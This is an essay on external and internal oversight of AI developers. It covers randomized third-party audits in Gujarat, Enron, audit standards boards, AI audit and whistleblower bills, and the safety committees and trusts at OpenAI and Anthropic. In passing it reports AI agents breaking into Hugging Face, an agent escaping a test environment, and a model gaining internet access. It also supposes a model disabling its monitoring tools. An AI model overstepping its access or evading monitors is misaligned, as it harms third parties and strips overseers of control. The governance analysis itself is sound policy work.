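In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat began requiring highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the state regulator. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while the measurements for a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Some auditors were evidently selling reports without taking all the measurements.

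In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system, which ran through 2009 and 2010. The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Technical staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

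Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at some plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for particulates, a type of air pollution, but only 41% were within it on the repeat readings. The auditors had placed 73% of the plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where a reading would look plausible and attract little attention. Only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that band.

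Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but auditors still reported more particulate readings just below the limit than the repeat measurements supported.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. At plants that discharged without further treatment, that would be a difference of about 43 milligrams per litre in one common measure of organic waste in water. The legal limit for those plants was 30 milligrams per litre.

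The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, mainly in water pollution. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could have been due to chance. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the average difference. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate shrank to 0.11, although they had reason to believe those readings were genuine.

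The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator reserved the harshest ones for plants far above the limit, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off utilities to about a tenth of the plants. Honest audits would probably have changed much less if the regulator had been unable or unwilling to act on them.

### Which part of the treatment worked

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, repeat readings and accuracy bonuses. But the new system can't have worked simply by attracting more honest firms, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants where the new rules applied.

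The accuracy bonuses probably helped. Reported pollution at plants under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began, with no similar rise elsewhere. Something else could have changed at the same time, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized comparison. The bonuses can't be the only reason these auditors reported higher readings, because they were already doing so in the first year.

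The researchers also found tentative evidence that the repeat readings helped. After the colleges had checked one of a firm's plants under the old system, the firm's reports on such plants became more accurate, even though the plants still paid in the same way.

Each part also prevents a problem that the others don't. If a central pool pays the auditor but the plant still chooses who gets the work, auditors will compete to be lenient. If the regulator assigns auditors but nobody checks their readings, a plant can offer a bribe. And if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring, even an honest auditor will skimp on the measurements. A government that copied only the cheapest part might get much less than the 80% reduction.

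Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. 3ie, an organisation that supported the study, says local conditions helped: court supervision, active citizens and a shared view that the old audits had failed.

Some of this would transfer to AI. A second team could rerun a random sample of an auditor's tests on the same version of a model, and a regulator could pay for the work from a levy on developers. But judging whether a company's managers take safety seriously is more subjective than reading a meter, and two honest auditors might disagree. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms to choose from, and random assignment does little if only three organisations can do the work.

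Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, a fund run by a regulator, or business customers could pay auditors instead. They like the incentives of insurers, who lose money if they misjudge a risk, but think there is too little evidence to recommend any one option. They wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

### Enron and the inspection of auditors

Independent AI auditors will act like financial accounting firms, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. One such firm, Arthur Andersen, was among the five largest in the world when its client Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001. Enron had used partnerships it controlled to keep debts and losses out of its accounts, which Andersen had approved. Weeks before the collapse, Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits since 1997 by more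 than $500 million.

In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, including consulting. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's accounting experts, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account. Andersen's staff later destroyed Enron documents as the investigation of Enron advanced. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its clients and nearly all of its staff.

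Brundage and colleagues cite Enron as a warning about auditors who get most of their revenue from a few large clients. But Enron provided less than 1% of the worldwide revenue of its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which was about $9.3 billion. That share is far below the 10% or 15% of fees at which common rules treat a client as a threat to an audit firm's independence. Enron's fees mattered much more to Andersen's Houston office and to the partner who ran the audit. A limit on dependence on one client therefore has to apply to the people who make the decisions as well as to the firm.

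Such limits would also be hard for AI auditors to meet. A firm needs at least seven clients of equal size to keep each below 15% of its revenue, and more than ten to keep each below 10%. A specialist in frontier AI would have to audit most of the industry or take on clients outside it.

Congress responded to Enron and similar scandals with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises the board, a non-profit corporation that sets auditing standards, inspects audit firms, and can fine them or bar them from auditing public companies. The act also banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Three former chairmen of the commission wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it, and companies still pay their own auditors. Duflo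 and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

In 2023, inspectors concluded that auditors had signed 46% of the audits they inspected without enough evidence, and in 2024 the figure was 39%. The inspectors concentrate on risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Some evidence suggests that inspection helps. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Phillip Lamoreaux, 2016) compares foreign audit firms that the board could inspect with firms in countries whose governments kept its inspectors out. The firms that the board could inspect were more likely to report serious weaknesses in their clients.

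The board's inspectors mostly review the auditor's files, while the colleges in Gujarat measured the pollution again. A file can show that an auditor skipped a step, but it may not show that the client's figures are wrong. For AI, an inspector could read the auditor's notes and also rerun some of the tests.

### An audit standards board

Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, which would accredit auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from those whose work is poor. It would be a non-profit, so it could pay more than a government agency, but a government would approve its standards. To limit capture, they would draw many of its board members from outside the AI and auditing industries, and let several governments appoint and remove members.

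Manheim and colleagues are more concerned with how quickly standards go out of date. They point out that in less than a year, ChatGPT gained a new underlying model and the ability to interpret and create images. A standard written for the original product would not have covered the later one. Published tests can also leak into training data, and companies tend to move as close as they can to any fixed limit. Manheim and colleagues call creating standards "actively harmful" if no organisation is responsible for updating them and removing obsolete ones. They propose an AI Audit Standards Board to do this, with participation from developers, governments and people whom AI systems have harmed.

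Frequent revision can also make results harder to compare over time. If the standard changes every six months, a company's result may get worse because the test became harder, as probably happened to some scores in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. A board could reduce this problem by keeping its broad goals fixed and changing only the methods.

Developers might also come to control the board, because they employ many of the people who understand the models. Manheim and colleagues raise this concern about the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body. They accept that developers must take part, but don't think developers should decide what counts as a pass.

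### The FRONTIER Act and other bills

The main federal proposal for compulsory audits is the FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats are sponsoring, according to LegiScan. Congressman Jay Obernolte's office said the bill would scale its requirements to the size of the developer and replace state audit rules. According to a PolicyRisk summary, the largest developers would undergo annual audits, and the government would license the independent verifiers.

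In September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told lawmakers that the company supported parts of the bill, including the audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI had backed state AI laws before but never a federal requirement for outside audits. A large developer can afford an audit more easily than a small rival, and would probably prefer one national rule to several state ones. OpenAI's support is therefore weak evidence that the audits would be strict, though it makes the requirement more likely to become law.

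The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. The same applies to the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in autumn 2025. Under their bill, the government would do the testing itself. Developers above a computing threshold would have to submit their models to a programme in the Department of Energy before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

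Government testers do not depend on a developer for their fees, and they can see classified information about weapons. Brundage and colleagues nevertheless favour private auditors under public supervision. They doubt that most governments can hire enough specialists or keep up with the technology, and they do not want one institution to control all AI oversight. But private auditors recruit from the same small group of specialists, so any advantage they have in expertise depends partly on offering higher salaries. A government could also pay more, as some central banks do.

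Illinois has passed an audit requirement, while California's legislature removed one from SB 53 before passing the bill. The EU's code of practice requires companies that sign it to use independent outside evaluators, but makes allowances if they can't find qualified ones.

### Who may audit

The White House accord of September 2026 also calls for outside auditors or evaluators, but it does not define who qualifies, what counts as independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap. Two developers could both keep the promise, one with a thorough examination and the other with a brief review by the firm that designed its safeguards. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, and independent checks on the quality of audits.

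Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and would benefit from a rule that favoured accredited firms. Brundage and colleagues include staff of organisations that evaluate AI models and might get more work from an audit requirement. The gap they point out is real, but their interests are a reason to look carefully at the proposed solutions. A requirement for years of formal auditing experience, for example, would suit established assurance firms and might exclude the small non-profits that have done much of the outside testing of frontier models.

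Very few people have the expertise to do these audits. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that organisations specialising in frontier AI evaluation employed only a few hundred people full time, and many experts in the field own shares in the companies they would examine. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the developer they audit, but let other team members keep their shares if they disclose them. They also propose waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. Someone who has just left a developer could take a narrow technical role under another lead auditor instead of waiting a long time. These are compromises, and a sceptical reader might not trust an audit team that included shareholders.

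A ban on owning shares would not make an evaluator fully independent, because even an evaluator that takes no money from developers needs their permission to test the next model before release, and may soften a finding to keep that access. Paying evaluators from a central fund, as Gujarat did with auditors, would solve this problem only if the law also gave evaluators a right of access.

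## Staff who report problems to overseers

Even an evaluator with a legal right of access has to know what to ask for. A developer's managers write its safety framework, transparency reports and quarterly summaries, and often choose which records an auditor sees first. If they leave out a failed test, an outsider reading those documents may never suspect it took place. But the people who ran the test can tell an overseer where to look.

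Staff who report problems can be wrong. An engineer may see only one team's work, misread a decision or hold a grudge, so an overseer should usually treat a disclosure as a lead to check.

### Who exposed 216 corporate frauds

There is little systematic evidence on whistleblowing at AI developers, but economists have studied it in corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, including Enron. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and removed smaller companies, foreign companies and weak cases, such as those that settled for less than $3 million. They then read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed the alleged fraud.

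In some cases the company itself revealed the fraud, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. The economists excluded these cases, which left 152.

| Who first exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | About 14% |
| The press | 13% |
| Industry regulators, such as those for energy or medicines | 13% |
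| Auditors | 10.5% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

Employees exposed about as many frauds as auditors and the SEC combined, although finding fraud was not usually their job. Giving more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements raised the press's share to 24%.

Employees' true share may be higher, because they may have secretly tipped off journalists or short sellers. The economists also credited whoever first brought a scandal to light, so they attributed Enron's exposure to the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than to Sherron Watkins, the executive widely known as the Enron whistleblower.

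The sample leaves out frauds that nobody caught, which the same economists later estimated to be about two-thirds of the total. It also leaves out frauds that a company stopped before they became public, so it is weak evidence of how well internal controls work. Because the companies settled, usually without admitting wrongdoing, some of the 216 cases may have been negligence or honest mistakes.

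Money seems to have encouraged employees to report fraud. In healthcare, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare companies do a lot of business with the government, and a federal law gives people who report fraud against the government 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. Those who won such cases in the sample received $46.7 million on average.

Of the employees who spoke up and gave their names, 82% said that they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed as a result. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client that year, compared with about 15% of those who had missed or kept quiet about one. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 gave employees legal protection against retaliation, but Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that it affected how often they came forward.

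Staff who report problems probably matter even more at AI developers, because analysts and short sellers work largely from financial reports, which contain almost nothing about how a model behaved in a safety test.

### Where a disclosure can stop

Suppose no auditor ever looks at Tarn's weapons test. An engineer notices that the novices used a version of the model that refused half their questions, and tells a manager. The manager has a release on Tuesday and replies that the team can look into the problem in the next round of testing.

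The engineer could use an anonymous internal channel, but if only four people have seen the test logs, Tarn's managers can guess who wrote the report. The engineer may also have shares that vest in the spring, or a visa that depends on the job. Fear can keep the engineer from reporting even if no one has made a threat.

If the engineer files a report, it may go to a lawyer who doesn't understand the test, or to a safety researcher who understands it but can't delay a release.

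The engineer can next go to a regulator, but has to work out whether the law protects the disclosure. Most American whistleblower laws cover reports of illegal conduct, and running a bad safety test is not in itself illegal. The official who receives the report also needs the expertise to understand it and the authority to demand the logs.

A journalist can publish without legal authority but needs proof. If the engineer hands over the logs, Tarn could dismiss the engineer and sue for breach of a confidentiality agreement. The article might alarm customers or prompt an investigation, but Tarn could keep selling the model.

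### OpenAI's exit agreements

Confidentiality agreements became a public issue in May 2024, when the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After the press coverage, OpenAI dropped the demand, said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and released most former employees from the promise.

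In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about AI. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough because many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. In July, anonymous whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements discouraged staff from talking to regulators. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make lawful disclosures. The law firm KKC calls the agreements illegal in *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections*, but it represented anonymous whistleblowers in the dispute.

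LawAI, a legal research institute, credits the controversy with helping to persuade legislators that existing law had gaps.

### Protections in California

SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for disclosures, or using contracts to prevent those disclosures. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Sayidali and colleagues object that the second condition is too demanding, because SB 53 sets such a high threshold for catastrophic risk.

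Tarn's engineer might do better under the first condition. A misleading account of the test in Tarn's published summary could violate SB 53, whether or not the model was dangerous.

The law covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It would not protect a contractor who came across the same logs or a programmer on another team. Another California law protects employees in general, but only if they report a suspected legal violation.

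Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to anyone who files a report and show the reports to officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding anyone accused in a report. A single manager therefore can't easily hide a concern. But the company still investigates itself, and the directors may not hear about a problem until weeks after a release.

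Retaliation is hard to prove because an employer can nearly always give another reason. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53 makes such disputes somewhat easier for the employee, who must show only that a protected disclosure contributed to the dismissal. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

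SB 53 doesn't offer whistleblowers a reward. Even if California paid them 30% of the largest penalty for a first violation, they would get only $300,000, far less than Kokotajlo stood to lose. A share of the penalty would be a weak incentive for senior staff at a successful developer, unless the penalties were much larger.

### The EU's reporting tool

The EU's AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a developer can use it to report suspected breaches of the AI Act anonymously and in any official EU language, then exchange encrypted messages with officials. The office can test models and demand documents, so a report made there is more likely to reach someone who can check it than a report made in California.

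Since August 2026 the EU's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff. It also protects people who go to the press if the authorities have not acted appropriately on a report, usually within three months, or if the public is in imminent danger.

A researcher in San Francisco can use the tool too, but would struggle to enforce the directive against an American employer in an American court. Most leading Western developers are based in the United States, so many of the people best placed to use the stronger protections cannot get them.

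### The federal whistleblower bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (U.S. Congress, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). The bill would protect employees who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or to the public's health or safety, even if their employer has not broken any law. Federal law has used that standard for government employees for decades, according to Sayidali and colleagues, and courts have not interpreted it as requiring a catastrophe.

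The bill would also stop employers from using contracts signed in advance to force retaliation disputes into private arbitration. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, names restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements as the main problem and says 22 groups support the bill. Some supporters want it to go further. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) suggests changes to the risks and people the bill covers, its penalties and remedies, and its reporting channels.

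In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, this time also covering contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress had not enacted the protections by early December, and the original bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

Federal legislation could also leave staff worse off. If Congress overrode state AI laws without replacing their whistleblower sections, employees in California would lose the protections SB 53 gives them. The National Whistleblower Center (2025) and allied groups raised this danger in a letter opposing such a measure. U.S. Congress' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a June 2026 draft that would have frozen state AI laws, did include a replacement section against retaliation.

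### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports*, 2026). On 9 October the company called their conduct a breach of trust and said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

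The researchers disagree. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, they said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. Balesni wrote that the company had fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Part of the dispute concerns METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate how its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Korbak said OpenAI told him, without further details, that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR. He said "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not give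 more specific reasons.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still break company rules by sending it a restricted document. A company can also enforce a rule only against its critics. To judge the case, outsiders would need to know what the three shared, what the written rules allowed, and how OpenAI had treated other people who broke them.

In April 2024, OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner for an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner said the document was a set of safety ideas that he had shared with outside researchers for feedback after removing sensitive material. He had earlier sent directors a memo criticising the company's security. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal.

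SB 53 would probably not have protected the conversations with METR, whatever they contained. It protects disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's managers, and colleagues with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. It does not cover disclosures to outside evaluators, even those the developer has hired to find out what went wrong.

The dismissals could make future investigations less informative. Staff who think a careless message to an evaluator could get them fired will probably send every answer through the company's lawyers, and the evaluator will hear mostly what management has approved. Nolan (2026) concludes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*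 that later in October, 20 House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers.

### What should stay confidential

Developers have good reasons to control some information, even when the person who wants to share it means well. A detailed account of how an agent escaped a test environment could help an attacker if the company has not yet fixed the vulnerability. Logs may contain users' private conversations, and each copy that leaves the company increases the risk of theft.

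A company that can't trust its staff with such material may also restrict it to fewer people. Fewer employees would then be able to notice a problem, which would weaken the source of information that whistleblower laws protect.

These reasons justify protecting technical details much more than they justify hiding the existence of a problem. Tarn's engineer could tell the attorney general that the company had tested the wrong version of its model, and would not have to reveal any test questions. Federal trade secrets law already makes a similar distinction. Since 2016 it has shielded people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. It doesn't shield someone who gives the same secret to a newspaper, or who reports a danger that doesn't violate any law.

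Legislators could add approved evaluators to the list of protected recipients, provided the evaluators store the material securely. Legislators could also follow the EU in protecting employees who go public after officials have had a fair chance to act. Without a deadline for officials, an employee could report a dangerous model in confidence and the company could keep selling it for a year while the regulator looked for someone qualified to assess the report.

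Another approach is to place government evaluators inside AI companies, as the draft SAFE AI Act would do (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). An engineer could then show an evaluator the logs without taking a copy out of the building, but would still need protection from dismissal. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law.

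## Directors, trustees and advisers as overseers inside a company

The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 addressed their letter to the company's safety oversight groups. Several developers have such a group, which may be a committee of directors, a trust that elects directors, or a panel of outside advisers. The White House accord calls for more committees of directors. These groups can often read documents that a regulator would have to demand, and they can object before a model is released. But the company they oversee supplies their information and, in many cases, chooses their members.

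Researchers who study AI ethics boards break the design into several choices: the board's responsibilities, legal form, members, voting rules and resources, and whether the company must follow its decisions. These choices affect whether the board can get the relevant facts, delay a release and survive a conflict with management.

### Google's nine-day council

In March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, a group of eight outsiders to advise it on the ethics of its AI work. Google chose the members, who included Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, and Dyan Gibbens, chief executive of a drone company. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove James over her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned. Google dissolved the council nine days after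 announcing it, before it had met.

Google reasonably sought a range of political views, since a panel that pleased all of its employees might have had little credibility with anyone else. But the first appointments matter a lot, because a new board has no record of good decisions to offset criticism. A company can ask a separate committee to choose the first members, as Meta did for its Oversight Board. This takes longer, but the committee can find out how staff and the public are likely to react before the company announces any names.

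If the company appoints the board's later members, it can gradually replace critics with friends. If members choose their own successors, the company loses that influence, but the members may keep choosing people who think as they do.

### Axon's armed drones

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had its ethics board review particular products, a more specific job than Google's council had. In 2019 the board advised against putting facial recognition in body cameras, and Axon agreed not to. A narrow remit like this gives a board a definite decision to influence, although a broader one would let it question the company's whole strategy.

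In spring 2022 the board voted eight to four against a small trial in which police would use drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon then announced that it would develop armed drones for schools. It had not first consulted the board about using them there. Within days Axon had paused the project and nine members, most of the board, had resigned.

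The members knew enough to object, because Axon had told them about the police trial, but they could only give advice. Their resignations drew attention to the plan and may have helped to stop it. Members can resign only once, though, and Axon lost the people who had spent three years learning about its products.

The board also had limited time. It held two official meetings a year, and Axon paid each member $5,000 annually plus $5,000 per meeting attended, or about $15,000 in all. Few members would have kept quiet to protect that income. Full-time members would have learned much more about the company, but they would have needed a salary, and fear of losing it would have given them a stronger reason to avoid an argument. A company can reduce this pressure by paying several years' funding up front into a trust it does not control.

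### Legal form and voting rules

A committee of employees usually learns more than outsiders who meet twice a year. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, for example, recommends whether a project should continue and under what conditions. But management can dismiss employees. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's ethical AI team, lost their jobs in December 2020 and February 2021, after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said that Gebru had resigned, which she denies, and that Mitchell had broken its security rules.

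A company can instead sign a contract with a separate body, promising to follow its decisions. If the company breaks the promise, a court will usually award compensation rather than order it to withdraw a model, and the body may receive very little if it has lost no money. Rights in a company's charter, or attached to a special share, are stronger because courts can usually enforce them directly. Companies rarely grant such rights because they would give up some control.

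Voting rules can matter as much as legal form. Suppose Tarn has a safety committee of five people, and each member independently has a 60% chance of thinking a model needs more work. If a simple majority can delay the release, the chance of a delay is 68%. If a delay needs four votes, the chance falls to 34%. If the model can't be released unless four members approve, the chance rises to 91%. Real members influence one another, so the exact figures would differ, but a company could make its committee much weaker by changing only the voting rule.

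### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's directors had far more formal power than Axon's advisers. They ran a nonprofit that controlled the company's commercial arm, and their duty was to the nonprofit's mission rather than to investors. On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive and a fellow director, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

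Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, according to Gioino (2026, *Harvard Law*). Many had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

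The directors could have stopped a release, but they may not have known enough to do so in time. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. A majority vote let the directors act quickly and in secret, so management could not block the dismissal. But because of the secrecy, few employees or investors understood the reasons, and the directors had almost no allies when the revolt began.

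Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Gioino that the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Altman stayed, while the directors who cared most about safety and several leading safety researchers left. Fried's argument depends partly on why the directors acted, which is disputed. An independent review by the law firm WilmerHale found that they acted because trust had broken down, not because they were worried about the safety of OpenAI's products. If so, the episode is weaker evidence about what would happen to a board that blocked a dangerous model and could show staff the test results.

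### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. At first the committee only made recommendations to the board (Carrier Management, 2024), and Altman was a member. He left that September, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. By February 2025, OpenAI (2025) said the committee oversaw major releases and could delay one until safety concerns were resolved.

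OpenAI says the committee receives regular reports on technical assessments of current and future models and on monitoring after release. It also hears from the safety and security teams. The committee sees much more than outsiders do, but employees who answer to management prepare most of the information, and a selective summary could mislead the committee as easily as the public.

Management also decides first. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and senior leadership approves or rejects its recommendations. The committee oversees those decisions and can correct a bad one, but it may have to do so days before a planned launch.

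The committee gained firmer legal backing in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities in their states, so they had a say in what happened to the nonprofit, which is now called the OpenAI Foundation. They agreed not to oppose the restructuring on several conditions:

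- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- When the directors make decisions about safety and security, they may consider only the mission, not the interests of shareholders.
- The committee belongs to the foundation and can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's. The chair can attend the company's board meetings and receives the safety information that its directors receive.
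- Within a year, the foundation must have at least two directors, including the chair, who are not directors of the company.
- The company must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

Under the last condition, the attorneys general would hear beforehand if OpenAI tried to abolish the committee after a disagreement. The committee therefore has officials outside the company with a reason to support it, which the directors lacked in 2023.

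Gioino notes that in June 2026 nearly every director of the foundation was still a director of the company too. If the committee halted a model over management's objections, the foundation's board would have to support the decision, and most of its members would have heard, as company directors, how much the delay was costing. The rule that they consider only the mission should help, but it is hard to prove what a director considered. Fried argues that the current directors are no more constrained than those of 2023 were, and adds that Altman selected them.

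Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, reviewed how well OpenAI had kept to the agreements after almost a year. It described what OpenAI should disclose so that the public and the attorneys general could judge this for themselves. They currently have little information. In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever held back a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

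### Safety cases before each step

A power to delay releases does not cover harm a model causes before release, such as the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. In August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that Astra, then unreleased, might meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development for a model at that level, whether or not the company plans to release it.

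OpenAI has since proposed using safety cases to review models sooner. A safety case, already used in aviation and nuclear power, is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because models gain unexpected abilities and are harder to analyse than aircraft.

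In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said a model would need one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. For Tarn's model, the earlier review might ask whether the model could disable the tools that monitor it, and the later one whether customers could get round its refusals. An objection at the earlier stage would also cause less disruption, since no customer would be waiting for the model.

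The usual weakness of a safety case is that the people who write it want the project to go ahead. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the preparation of the aircraft's safety case had suffered from a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. An independent adviser had missed the errors. Reviewers at an AI developer would need time to look for evidence against the safety case and the authority to reject it. Otherwise, the process could produce long documents that all reach the same conclusion.

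OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. The pause is evidence of the company's caution at the time, but because management accepted it, it does not show whether the company's overseers could have imposed one if management had refused.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave its overseers a special share instead of a committee. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that balance, so members of the public can't sue if they think the directors have neglected safety.

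The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to make the directors take the balance seriously. When Anthropic set it up in 2023, the trust gained the right to elect a growing number of directors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). It now elects four of the seven through a Class T share that pays no dividends. It can generally remove those directors too, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public.

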